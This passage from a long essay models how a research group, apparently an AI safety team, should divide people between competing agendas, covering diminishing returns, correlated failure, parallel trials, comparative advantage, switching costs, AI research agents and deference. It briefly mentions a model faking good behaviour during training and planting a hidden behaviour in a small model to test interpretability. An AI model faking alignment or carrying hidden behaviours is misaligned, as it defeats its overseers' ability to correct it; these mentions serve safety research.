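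Diminishing returns give even a risk-neutral research group a reason to split. If every person on A added as much as the first, camp 1 would want everybody there. Attitudes to risk don't matter to the twelve researchers because their problem has only two outcomes, so cautious and bold people alike should prefer a 0.526 chance of success to a 0.486 chance. Risk aversion becomes relevant when successes differ in size or when a failure could do harm.

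Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out another difference from finance. Two shares that double are worth twice as much as one, but two solutions to the same problem may be worth little more than the better one. A second agenda is therefore useful mainly when the first fails.

Diminishing returns can justify a broad portfolio. With nine people on A and three on B, the ninth person on A adds about 0.012 by camp 1's estimates. The first person on a third agenda would add 26% of its ceiling, so moving someone there would be worthwhile if that ceiling were above about 0.045. The group could therefore be right to assign someone to an agenda with a 95% chance of being impossible. This holds only if a lone researcher can make useful progress.

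### When an agenda needs a critical mass

Kitcher also considered a return function shaped like an S, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If an agenda needs M people to reach its ceiling, then n people give it a chance of

ceiling × (3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³),

and people beyond M add nothing. Suppose M is 18 for both A and B.

| People on the agenda | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
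| Share of the ceiling | 1% | 7% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 93% | 100% |

Each newcomer now adds more than the one before until the agenda has nine people. If two camps of six each work on their own agenda, each agenda reaches only 7/27, or about 26%, of its ceiling. Both camps think the two ceilings sum to 0.6, so both put the group's chance of success at 0.6 × 7/27 ≈ 0.156.

They could instead toss a coin and put all twelve people on the winner's agenda, which would bring that agenda to 20/27 of its ceiling. The camp that wins the toss would then put the chance of success at 0.5 × 20/27 = 0.370, and the camp that loses would put it at 0.1 × 20/27 = 0.074. Before the toss, each camp expects an average of 0.222, which is much better than the 0.156 it expects from an even split. With the earlier return function, the coin toss was worse than an even split.

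An even split is better than putting everyone on one agenda chosen by coin toss when M, the number of people an agenda needs to reach its ceiling, is smaller than the group of twelve, and worse when M is larger. Kitcher reports a similar result for a group that agrees about the ceilings, where everyone should work on the better method once it could absorb the whole group.

But the camp that loses the toss would have to work on an agenda it thinks nearly hopeless. If its six members were only half as productive as a result, the group would have the equivalent of nine people, and each camp's average would fall to 0.150, slightly worse than the even split. That camp would also have a reason to back out as soon as it lost the toss.

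Taking turns is easier to accept, but whether it does better than splitting depends on why an agenda needs so many people. If it needs a certain amount of total labour, twelve people for three years do as much as six people for six years, and taking turns gives the same 0.156 as splitting. If it needs many people working at the same time, for example because they have different skills, each agenda could reach 20/27 of its ceiling during its turn, for a total of 0.444, provided one turn is long enough. Real agendas probably fall in between, and people lose time whenever they change subject. However, if the first agenda succeeds, the group can skip the second turn.

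### Agendas that fail together

A and B complement each other unusually well, because B can work only in cases where A can't. Dasgupta and Maskin note that this sometimes happens in basic research, when only one approach is right and nobody knows which. Other agendas share an assumption and fail together if it is false.

Suppose two agendas each succeed with probability 0.5 if a shared assumption holds, and never succeed otherwise. If the assumption has a 0.6 chance of holding, each agenda has a 0.3 chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45. For two independent agendas that each have a 0.3 chance, it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

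| Relation between two agendas that each have a 0.3 chance | Chance that at least one works |
| --- | --- |
| At most one can work | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.51 |
| Shared assumption | 0.45 |
| Always succeed or fail together | 0.30 |

A third agenda based on the same assumption would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.45 to 0.525, and adding more could not raise it above 0.6. A group can therefore benefit from choosing a weaker agenda that fails for different reasons. An independent second agenda with a 0.22 chance of success would help the group more than the correlated one with a 0.3 chance.

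Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind. They examined how seven AI safety techniques would fare under seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a system that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three techniques shared nearly all their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The weaknesses of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model, overlapped less.

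Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions from the leading ones, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Their ratings are theoretical judgements, which they call exploratory, so a group should treat them as questions to ask about its agendas. They also found that all but one of the techniques could fail if models generalise from their training in dangerous ways, so research on generalisation might help several agendas.

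### Why people choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin proved that competition can make research projects too similar. In their model, two rivals each choose a project from a line. Projects closer together have more strongly correlated results, and unusual projects, near the ends of the line, cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the winner receives all of that benefit. When a rival moves towards a more unusual project, it becomes more likely that one of them succeeds when the other fails. But part of this gain goes to the other rival, so neither moves far enough. They proved the same for projects that either succeed or fail, without assuming that the winner receives the full benefit.

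For example, suppose one researcher already works on one of the two agendas with the shared assumption, and a second researcher must choose between the other, similar agenda and an independent one with a 0.25 chance of success. The independent agenda is better for the group because it gives a 0.475 chance that at least one agenda succeeds, against 0.45 for the similar agenda. But suppose the second researcher wants only to win a prize, which goes to whoever succeeds, or to one of the two at random if both do. That researcher will choose the similar agenda, because it gives them a 0.225 chance of the prize, against 0.2125 for the independent one.

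Kitcher's point about ambition still holds, because competition for credit can spread people across agendas better than following the evidence does, even if a good plan would spread them better still.

Other models of competition give different results. *The road not taken*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, finds that more intense competition between firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* finds that firms can diversify too much when they try to pre-empt their rivals. Dasgupta and Maskin's result also depends on unusual projects costing more, since otherwise both rivals would choose projects as different as possible. Colleagues who share a goal can avoid much of the problem, but only if they care more about the group's success than about who gets the credit.

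Even scientists who don't compete may stay too close to existing work. Mandler (2011) shows that scientists who each pick the project with the highest expected value can choose slight variations on old research over new lines that would eventually lead to more valuable follow-up projects.

AI tools may now add to the similarity between research ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five ways of organising them into research agents. The average distance between the texts of these ideas was 7.5% smaller than between human papers in the same areas. Switching to a different model did not restore the variety. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the gap with human papers was widest for the largest, GPT-5.4.

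A group may make more progress if its members start from different ideas. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. When all nine started from the same place, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when each began with a different vague suggestion. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of AI researchers that mostly converged on a single method partway through. Only about a fifth of their final score came after that. Convergence may have slowed them down, or they may have made the easy gains first.

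### Parallel paths and early stopping

A group can start more agendas than it intends to finish. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended this to the US Air Force for cases where it wants a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson (1961). The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 probability of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing takes $100 million and 50 months.

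With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both designs are bad falls to 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million. The second prototype saves $2 million on average, and the aircraft is ready sooner.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of testing prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. This is the cheapest plan but also the slowest.

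| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

How many agendas a group should back at once depends on how much delay costs. If a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars, testing agendas one at a time is better than testing two at once. AI safety researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years should therefore run more agendas in parallel than colleagues who expect to have decades.

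A group can also combine the two approaches by running several projects in each round. In Scherer's simulations of projects that each had a 1% chance of success, spreading the trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, but further rounds added little. A group has more reason to work in sequence if later projects can use lessons from finished ones, and more reason to work in parallel if teams can learn from each other as they go.

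The atomic bomb project shows why it can be unwise to drop the weakest-looking approaches too early. According to Scherer, the US authorities began with five ways of producing the bomb material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The apparent ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled its plant less than a year later.

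### Which agenda to try first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of the problem of what to try first. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and range of possible rewards. She can open one box at a time and, when she stops, keeps only the best reward she has found.

The solution gives each box a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

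This can mean trying the worse-looking option first. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. But alpha's reservation price is about 56 and omega's is about 58, so the company should try omega first. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

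When every option aims at the same goal, the rule simplifies to next trying whichever has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. Suppose a trial could settle whether A or B can work. Camp 1 thinks A is five times as likely to work as B, but would still agree to try B first if B's trial cost less than a fifth as much. If the trials cost the same, the camps will disagree about the order, but the order makes little difference. Camp 1 expects to need 1.5 trials if A goes first and 1.9 if B does, and in either order the second agenda gets tested if the first fails. The order matters more if time may run out before the second trial.

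Weitzman lists many things the general rule leaves out, including parallel work, abandoning a project midway, and results that bear on other projects. The last matters for A and B because ruling out A would raise camp 1's credence that B can work from 0.1 to 0.2. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, studies two projects of which exactly one can succeed. Running both costs more but can produce more data, and each project's results are evidence about the other. A group may also commit to an agenda without testing it first. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that when Pandora can take a box unopened, the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop may both change.

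### Turning a disagreement into a schedule

A pilot study lets the camps argue about a prediction instead of the whole agenda. Before it starts, they need to agree on the experiment, what will count as passing, the date of the decision, and how many people will switch agendas after each result. Each camp should also write down how likely it thinks a pass is. If both give the same probability, the pilot won't settle their disagreement.

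An imperfect test can still be worth running. In the case where each agenda needs 18 people, suppose the pilot uses up a sixth of the group's effort, leaving the equivalent of ten people. They all then work on the agenda the test favours, which brings it to 58% of its ceiling. A camp that is sure of its estimates expects a 0.292 chance of success if the test favours the right agenda and 0.058 if it doesn't. Both camps should prefer this to a coin toss if the test is right at least 71% of the time.

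The pilot has to use few resources, which is a problem if the agenda needs a critical mass. Three people would reach only 7% of the ceiling. They would fail to solve the problem about 96% of the time if A's ceiling were 0.5 and 99% of the time if it were 0.1, so the group would learn almost nothing from their failure. A better pilot tests an assumption that the agenda depends on. For interpretability, colleagues could train a hidden behaviour into a small model and see whether the interpretability team finds it.

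A group may also need a rule against stopping too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found in trial runs that its AI agents committed to an approach after too little exploration, so it required them to explore for 48 hours before starting to write a paper, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. A human group could promise each pilot a minimum period before anyone may propose closing it.

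Sometimes no early test exists. An agenda meant for AI systems far more capable than today's may not show its flaws until those systems exist. The group then has to divide its people using its present estimates, splitting them evenly if returns diminish from the start, and otherwise taking turns or tossing a coin. It can still set a date for reviewing the plan, but slow progress by then is weak evidence against A if both camps had predicted it.

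### What the rest of the field is doing

Now suppose that 20 people outside the group already work on A and nobody works on B. With the original return function, camp 1 thinks one more person on A would add about 0.0003 to the chance of success, while the first person on B would add 0.026 and even the twelfth would add about 0.001. Camp 1 should therefore want the whole group on B, which it thinks would raise the total chance from 0.499 to 0.596. Camp 2 wants the same, so the camps agree on how to assign people even though they still disagree about both ceilings.

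Six outsiders on A are enough for camp 1 to prefer B for the group's first person, provided they do comparable work and share their results. If each of the 20 outsiders contributed only a quarter as much as a member of the group, they would count as five people, and camp 1 would start with A. The portfolios that some AI companies publish can help with the count, though it is hard to tell from a job title what someone works on.

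Critical mass can reverse the advice, because a few outsiders already working on an agenda can be a reason to join it. If A needs 18 people and has six outsiders, the group's twelve members would bring it to its ceiling, so camp 1 should want them all to join. If A already has 20 people, the twelve would add nothing, which is a reason to work on something else.

A field may therefore need several agendas even if each group in it backs only one. Concentrating on one agenda helps a group's members share tools, check each other's work and train newcomers. Suppose each agenda takes up one person's time with supervision and maintenance that don't directly raise its chance of success. With no outsiders, camp 1 would still back both agendas, with eight people on A and two on B, because this gives a 0.500 chance of success, compared with 0.482 for A alone. If each agenda took up two people's time,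 backing A alone would be better, with a chance of 0.475 compared with 0.465 for backing both.

A group can easily miss these costs when it judges its projects one by one. Francetich and Gambardella show that projects with shared management should be assessed together, because dropping two at once may save more than they contribute. *The optimal management of research portfolios* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis undervalues libraries and scientific equipment, which make all of an organisation's scientists more productive. Shared tools also make a second agenda cheaper, but agendas that use the same tools may rest on the same assumptions and fail together.

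Trying to fill a gap in the field works poorly if every group picks the same gap. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that some duplication of research among firms is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competition can produce too much of it.

Suppose two groups of twelve both accept camp 1's estimates and both work entirely on A. The best division of all 24 people is fifteen on A and nine on B. Each group sees twelve outsiders on A and none on B, so each moves nine of its own people to B. That leaves six people on A and eighteen on B, with a 0.517 chance of success instead of the 0.588 each group expected. At the next review, each group sees that A is short of people and moves everyone back. This could repeat indefinitely. Telling each other their plans or moving one group at a time would solve the problem. Even without talking,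 if each group had moved only five people, the result would have been fourteen on A and ten on B, almost as good as the best division.

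## Who should work on which agenda?

Suppose the twelve researchers, nine in camp 1 and three in camp 2, have agreed to put seven people on agenda A and five on agenda B. They still have to decide who goes where. Even if everyone in camp 2 works on B, two more people have to come from camp 1, whose members think B has at most a 10% chance of working. The group could ask for volunteers, pick the two who would be best at B, or pick the two whose absence would set A back least.

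### Comparative advantage

Take two researchers, Ana and Ben. The table gives the units of useful work each could do in a year.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

If the group needs one of them on each agenda, and a unit is worth the same on either, Ana should take B and Ben should take A. Together they would produce 6 + 8 = 14 units, compared with 10 + 2 = 12 if they swapped. Ana is the better researcher on both agendas and does better on A than on B, but moving Ana from A to B loses 4 units, while moving Ben loses 6.

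The person with the comparative advantage in a task is the one who gives up the least other work to do it. For each unit of work on B, Ana gives up about 1.7 units on A, while Ben gives up 4. Ana therefore has the comparative advantage in B, and Ben has it in A, even though Ana is better at A than he is.

All this assumes that somebody has to work on B. If both of them worked on A, the total would be 18. *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point with another pair. Carlie can produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave can produce 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should do it. If each role needs only one person, Dave should do the research, for a total of 8 instead of 6.

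The example of Carlie and Dave also shows that the usual way of calculating comparative advantage can mislead. For each unit of research, Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach and Dave gives up 4, which suggests that Carlie should do the research. That would be right if they could divide their time. Suppose the organisation needed one unit of research and could use any amount of outreach. Carlie could do the research in half a year and spend the other half on outreach, so the pair would produce 7.5 units of outreach instead of the 7 they would produce if Dave did the research. But when each person has to fill a whole post, the group should compare the totals for each assignment. For Ana and Ben, both methods give the same answer.

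80,000 Hours defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, relative to others likely to take it. Dave would be 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and 50% as productive in research, so Dave's fit is better in outreach. Dave should still do the research, because personal fit doesn't depend on which jobs the group needs to fill.

The two camps won't agree that a unit is worth the same on either agenda. If a unit on B is worth v units on A, the group gets 8 + 6v when Ana takes B and 10 + 2v when she takes A, so she should take B if v is above 0.5. With equal numbers on both agendas, camp 1 would put v at only 0.2, because it thinks B's ceiling is a fifth of A's. With seven people on A and five on B, v is about 0.9 by the group's pooled estimates but 0.36 by camp 1's, so only the pooled estimates would put Ana on B. If the group pools its estimates to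 set the portfolio, it should also use them to assign people. Otherwise camp 1 will keep its best researchers for A.

### Choosing as part of a community

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people who share aims use a "portfolio approach" to choose their work. They list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal allocation of people, and then each consider how to move the community towards that allocation. In "single-player" thinking, by contrast, each person treats everyone else's choices as fixed and looks for the best remaining opportunity.

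The portfolio approach can lead someone to work on a problem they consider less important. For example, someone trained in medicine who thinks AI is a bigger danger than pandemics might work on pandemics instead of retraining in machine learning, because the community needs people on both problems and few of its members have medical training. Greg Lewis, a doctor, chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason.

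80,000 Hours qualifies this advice because nobody knows the ideal allocation and many people won't move even if it would help. Judging someone's comparative advantage also takes more information than judging their fit, since it depends on how good everyone else would be at every option. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the job where a person would do the most good if nobody else changed plans, and adjusting only if there is good evidence about other people.

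The advice is easiest to follow when two people who know each other are comparing the same two roles. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and Matt would earn more, so Todd became the chief executive. If Todd had been choosing alone, his best option might have been to earn money.

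Comparative advantage matters only if people respond to each other's choices. In the example of Carlie and Dave, if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research after all, because a second person in outreach adds nothing. 80,000 Hours warns that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore what others do. This is a serious limit for a group with two camps, since the group gains nothing from Ana moving to B if Ben is already there and refuses to leave.

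*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post about hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, is more sceptical. It describes applicants who decide to stay in their jobs because they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database, without considering what other organisations need. Such an applicant might do more good as a mediocre graphic designer at an organisation that needs one. Applicants also don't know who else has applied, so the post advises them to apply and let the hiring manager compare. It says the theory of comparative advantage works for two friends who are the only candidates for two jobs with one opening each, but argues that such cases are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps.

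A group of twelve is closer to the two friends than to a job market, because its members can find out what everyone else can do. But it may not have a fixed set of posts to fill. Suppose it can hire an outsider who would produce 5 units on either agenda. The group would produce 23 units if the outsider took B and Ana and Ben both worked on A, but only 19 if Ana moved to B and the outsider joined Ben on A. Before asking anyone to switch, the group should check whether it could hire someone for the other agenda instead.

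### Working on an agenda one doubts

The calculation for Ana and Ben ignores their beliefs. If Ana works less well on B because she thinks it is hopeless, the estimate of 6 units may be too high. If her output on B falls by more than a third, to below 4 units, the total drops below 12 and Ben should take B instead, provided his output on B doesn't suffer too.

The same reasoning applies to the two people from camp 1 whom the group wants to move to B. By the pooled estimates, moving the first is worthwhile if that person would be more than about 41% as productive on B as they usually are. For the second, the threshold is about 72%, because B would already have the first. A group with reluctant members might therefore do better with eight people on A and four on B than with its ideal split.

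Kitcher's altruistically rational scientists wouldn't need such a discount, since they care whether the community finds the truth, not whether they personally do. But assuming that scientists are rational in this sense can come close to assuming the answer. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that one could define a rational scientist as someone who chooses whatever gives the community its best chance. Individual and collective rationality would then never conflict, by definition, but the definition wouldn't help a group predict whether Ana will work hard on B.

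One reason to assign people to agendas they believe in is that research requires many small choices that no plan covers. For example, someone has to decide whether an experiment failed because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. Suppose a result is four times as likely if agenda B can't work as if it can. A believer who gave B a 0.5 chance of working falls to 0.2 and may reasonably try again. A sceptic who started at 0.1 falls to about 0.03 and will want to stop. If sceptics run B, they may abandon it before it has had a fair trial.

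A sceptic's doubts are more useful when an experiment succeeds. A believer may start building on the result at once, but a sceptic will probably ask for another test and is more likely to find any mistake behind the result. So a group might let believers decide how to pursue an agenda and ask a sceptic to check its successes. This takes less of the sceptic's time than transferring them fully to the agenda.

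Evidence on whether researchers do better when they choose their own direction is suggestive but indirect. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. The institute gives scientists long-term support, tolerates early failures and lets them change direction, while NIH grants are shorter and tied more closely to particular projects. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and more often moved into new lines of research.

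The institute's scientists had more time and security as well as more freedom, so the study can't show how much the freedom contributed. The institute also chooses people for their promise, and its selectors may have noticed things that a comparison of past records doesn't capture. The study is better evidence for giving good researchers long, flexible funding than for letting every member of a group pick an agenda.

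A research group could take a middle course between matching people to their beliefs and ignoring those beliefs, by looking for members who are nearly indifferent between A and B before asking a convinced opponent to move. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which a person values one option at 10 and another at 11, while the rest of the community values the first at 30 and the second at 10. It suggests taking the first, because the small sacrifice brings the others a large gain and earns goodwill. Camp 1 may include some nearly indifferent members, since people who share roughly the same estimates will still differ in their skills and in how much they care about what they work on.

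### What it costs to change topic

Researchers who are willing to change agendas still need time to do it. Viola imagines a chemist who has always used X-rays and now wants to build models. Even if the chemist has the skill, preparing the laboratory and reading the recent literature might take weeks, and training for a new kind of experiment could take months.

*The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is the largest study of what researchers lose by changing topics. They measured how far each of millions of papers departed from its authors' earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the authors had cited before. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were in the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed a similar pattern, and the penalty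 has grown over the past five decades.

Selection could explain some of this, since people may move because their old research is going badly, and their next project might have done poorly in any field. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined events that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into a new one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They still found substantial penalties, which makes it less likely that struggling researchers account for the whole effect. But citations measure recognition as well as quality, and a newcomer's paper may get fewer of them because the author is unknown in the field.

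Studies of other careers and outcomes mostly reach the same conclusion. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that when biomedical researchers become one standard deviation more specialised, their papers receive about 25.7% more citations. The study follows the same people over time, so fixed differences in talent can't explain the result. The reward shrinks with experience, but specialising didn't harm researchers at any career stage studied.

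PhD applicants can also face a penalty for changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that an average change of field lowers an applicant's chance of getting into a PhD programme by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, a relative drop of 5.3%. This is much smaller than the gap in citations. The penalty appeared to be about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, though this difference was not statistically significant on the main measure. If the difference is real, someone moving from A to B might benefit from working with an established member of B from the start.

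*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others during the first dozen years of their careers and more than others after that. It suggests that some young scientists switch because their topic is uninteresting or too hard to make progress on. If so, low productivity would be a cause of switching as well as a possible result. Established scientists may also find it easier to recruit collaborators who know the new topic. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a group should send its senior members to B.

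Changing direction can also be expensive for whoever wants the change. Kyle Myers studied how scientists respond when the NIH offers grants for research on particular topics. His working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a fairly small move, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also concludes that switching costs are large. Scientists respond much more to grant calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*.

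These figures measure what it takes to attract scientists who could apply for other grants, not how much output is lost once someone has moved. A salaried member of a small group might switch for nothing if a colleague made a good case. Myers also finds that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A group could likewise use an open call to attract people who are well placed to do the work, by describing the posts on B and seeing who comes forward before it assigns anyone.

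Staying with a topic also has drawbacks when the field moves on. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 machine-learning researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012. In late 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, began the rise of deep learning. Bao and colleagues used a language model to score from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their old ones.

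After 2012, a researcher whose work was 10 points closer to their earlier papers published about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences, but those papers ranked an average of 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Researchers who had published the most were the least likely to change direction, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

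Bao and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the citation penalty for sticking with old topics arose because those topics had become unpopular. They also accept that the people who moved furthest may have had skills that suited deep learning, in which case others would have gained less by following them. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones still published more, but the difference in citation rank was only about one percentile point and could have been chance.

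This effect is much smaller than Hill and colleagues' pivot penalty, and it comes from machine learning, where one approach overtook the rest within a few years. Researchers who change topic should usually expect worse results at first. The machine learning result is a reason to move people when there is strong evidence that their agenda is becoming obsolete, but camps that disagree deeply are unlikely to agree on when that has happened.

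The group should also consider how much time it has left. Suppose Ana now works on A and Ben on B, and each would lose half a year's output by swapping. If they swapped, they would produce 7 units instead of 12 in the first year, and 14 instead of 12 in every later year. They would make up the lost output only halfway through the fourth year. A group that expects dangerous AI systems within three years should leave them where they are, even though swapping would produce more in the long run.

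A group can often change its portfolio more easily by hiring than by moving people between agendas, because every scientist has to train once, but those who move have to train again. But new recruits will later help choose others, and in Viola's example a Copernican is unlikely to hire a Ptolemaic, so a small imbalance between camps could grow with each appointment.

### When AI agents do much of the work

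Everything so far treats people as the scarce input, but this is changing in AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic also has unusual access to AI models and computing power, so a small safety group may be well behind.

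Agents can take on increasingly long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. It also describes a shift in which models carry out more of the research while people still choose the problems. Computing power then limits how many experiments a group can run, and human judgement limits how many it can choose and check well.

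Computing power is much easier to reassign than people. A group can move it from A to B in a day, in any proportion, with no retraining. If agents run the experiments on B, camp 2 could give B a serious trial without persuading anyone in camp 1 to leave a career built on A. The camps would still have to agree on how to divide the computing budget, but a mistake would be easier to reverse.

People's comparative advantage would increasingly be in judging results. Suppose agents run all the experiments, and the table for Ana and Ben now shows how many results each can check properly in a week. If the agents produce more than the two can check, Ana should still take B, because the pair then check 14 results a week instead of 12. But if the group can afford only enough computing for five results on A and two on B, they can check everything under either arrangement. Checking speed then doesn't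 matter, so each person should work on the agenda where their judgement is most reliable. A sceptic might then be a good choice for B, since agents can produce a steady supply of apparent successes for someone to examine.

Judgement may not stay scarce for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step within a project is easier to test than choosing between agendas, where nobody may know the right answer for years. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which only computing power limits the pace of progress.

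If agents could fully replace researchers, the two camps would have less to argue about. With twelve workers, camp 1 wants nine on A and camp 2 wants three. In Kitcher's formula, the best difference in staffing between the two agendas depends on their ceilings and on how quickly added workers bring them closer to those ceilings, not on the total number of workers, as long as there are enough to split. So if agents raised the group's effective labour to 48 workers, camp 1 would want 27 on A and camp 2 would want 21. Either split would bring both agendas to within about 0.2% of their ceilings.

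More labour would then add almost nothing to A or B, and by either camp's estimates there would still be a 40% chance that both fail. The group would do better to use its people and computing power to look for an agenda C that could work if A and B can't.

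## How far should a junior researcher follow a senior one?

A thirteenth researcher, Mia, joins the group straight from university and has to choose between agenda A and agenda B. She has read a few papers on each. The most experienced member of camp 1 advises her to work on A. If she takes the advice because of who gave it, she is deferring. Deference means adopting or acting on another person's judgement because it is theirs.

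Following may well be the best choice for Mia, but it can still be bad for the group. If every newcomer follows the same person, a portfolio that seems to reflect many people's judgement will mostly reflect one person's.

### The case for following

A senior researcher knows which ideas people have tried and why they failed. Working on the same agenda also gives Mia someone to check her results and tools that already work. If she starts on B alone, she may spend months building what A's team already has.

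Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, advises juniors to defer to their adviser when choosing projects and to rely more on their own judgement over time. His rough rule is to defer for about three years. Shah guessed that more than 95% of people starting an AI PhD at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad research ideas. Newcomers often don't know the existing work, misread the field's goal, or lack the intuitions that come from running experiments, and clever reasoning rarely makes up for these gaps. He very rarely sees a first-year student's intuitions beat a professor's, but sees this more often from the fourth year on.

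These are one supervisor's impressions rather than survey results. Shah also predicted that over 80% of people finishing the PhD would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones. That could be true even if deferring to senior researchers had slowed them down. It would be more useful to know whether they wish they had spent more time on their seniors' ideas and less on their own. Shah accepts that many students defer too much throughout the PhD.

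Shah's advice assumes hours of continuing feedback. If an expert recommends a topic in a five-minute conversation, Shah thinks the newcomer should work out how solving it would reduce the risk from AI, and may reasonably choose something else. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argues that some young people have excellent ideas and should not adopt the taste of most senior researchers. Three years is long enough to lose interest in a good question that nobody senior cares about. Shah concedes this risk but would still bet against any particular junior's intuition.

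### Acting on one view and stating another

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, describes a case in which ten good safety researchers all believe different things and a newcomer has no reason to trust one over another. The newcomer's credence in each view should be 10%. But research involves many small decisions, and a mixture of ten views gives little guidance on any of them. The newcomer will get more done by picking one researcher, adopting that person's view completely and working on their agenda, despite a 90% chance that it's the wrong one.

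Nanda therefore tries to keep what the arguments suggest to him separate from what he concludes after taking other people's opinions into account. The combined conclusion is usually the better guide to a big decision, but his own reading of the arguments is more useful to colleagues because it contains something they don't already have.

Mia might estimate from her own reading a ceiling of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. After hearing the senior researcher, she swaps the two numbers. If she tells the group only her new estimates, A will seem to have gained a supporter, although nobody has found new evidence for it.

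This can distort the portfolio. Suppose that before Mia arrived, six of camp 1's nine members had copied their senior colleague's estimate. Averaging all twelve estimates would still put seven people on A and five on B, but averaging only the six independent ones, three from each camp, would put six on each.

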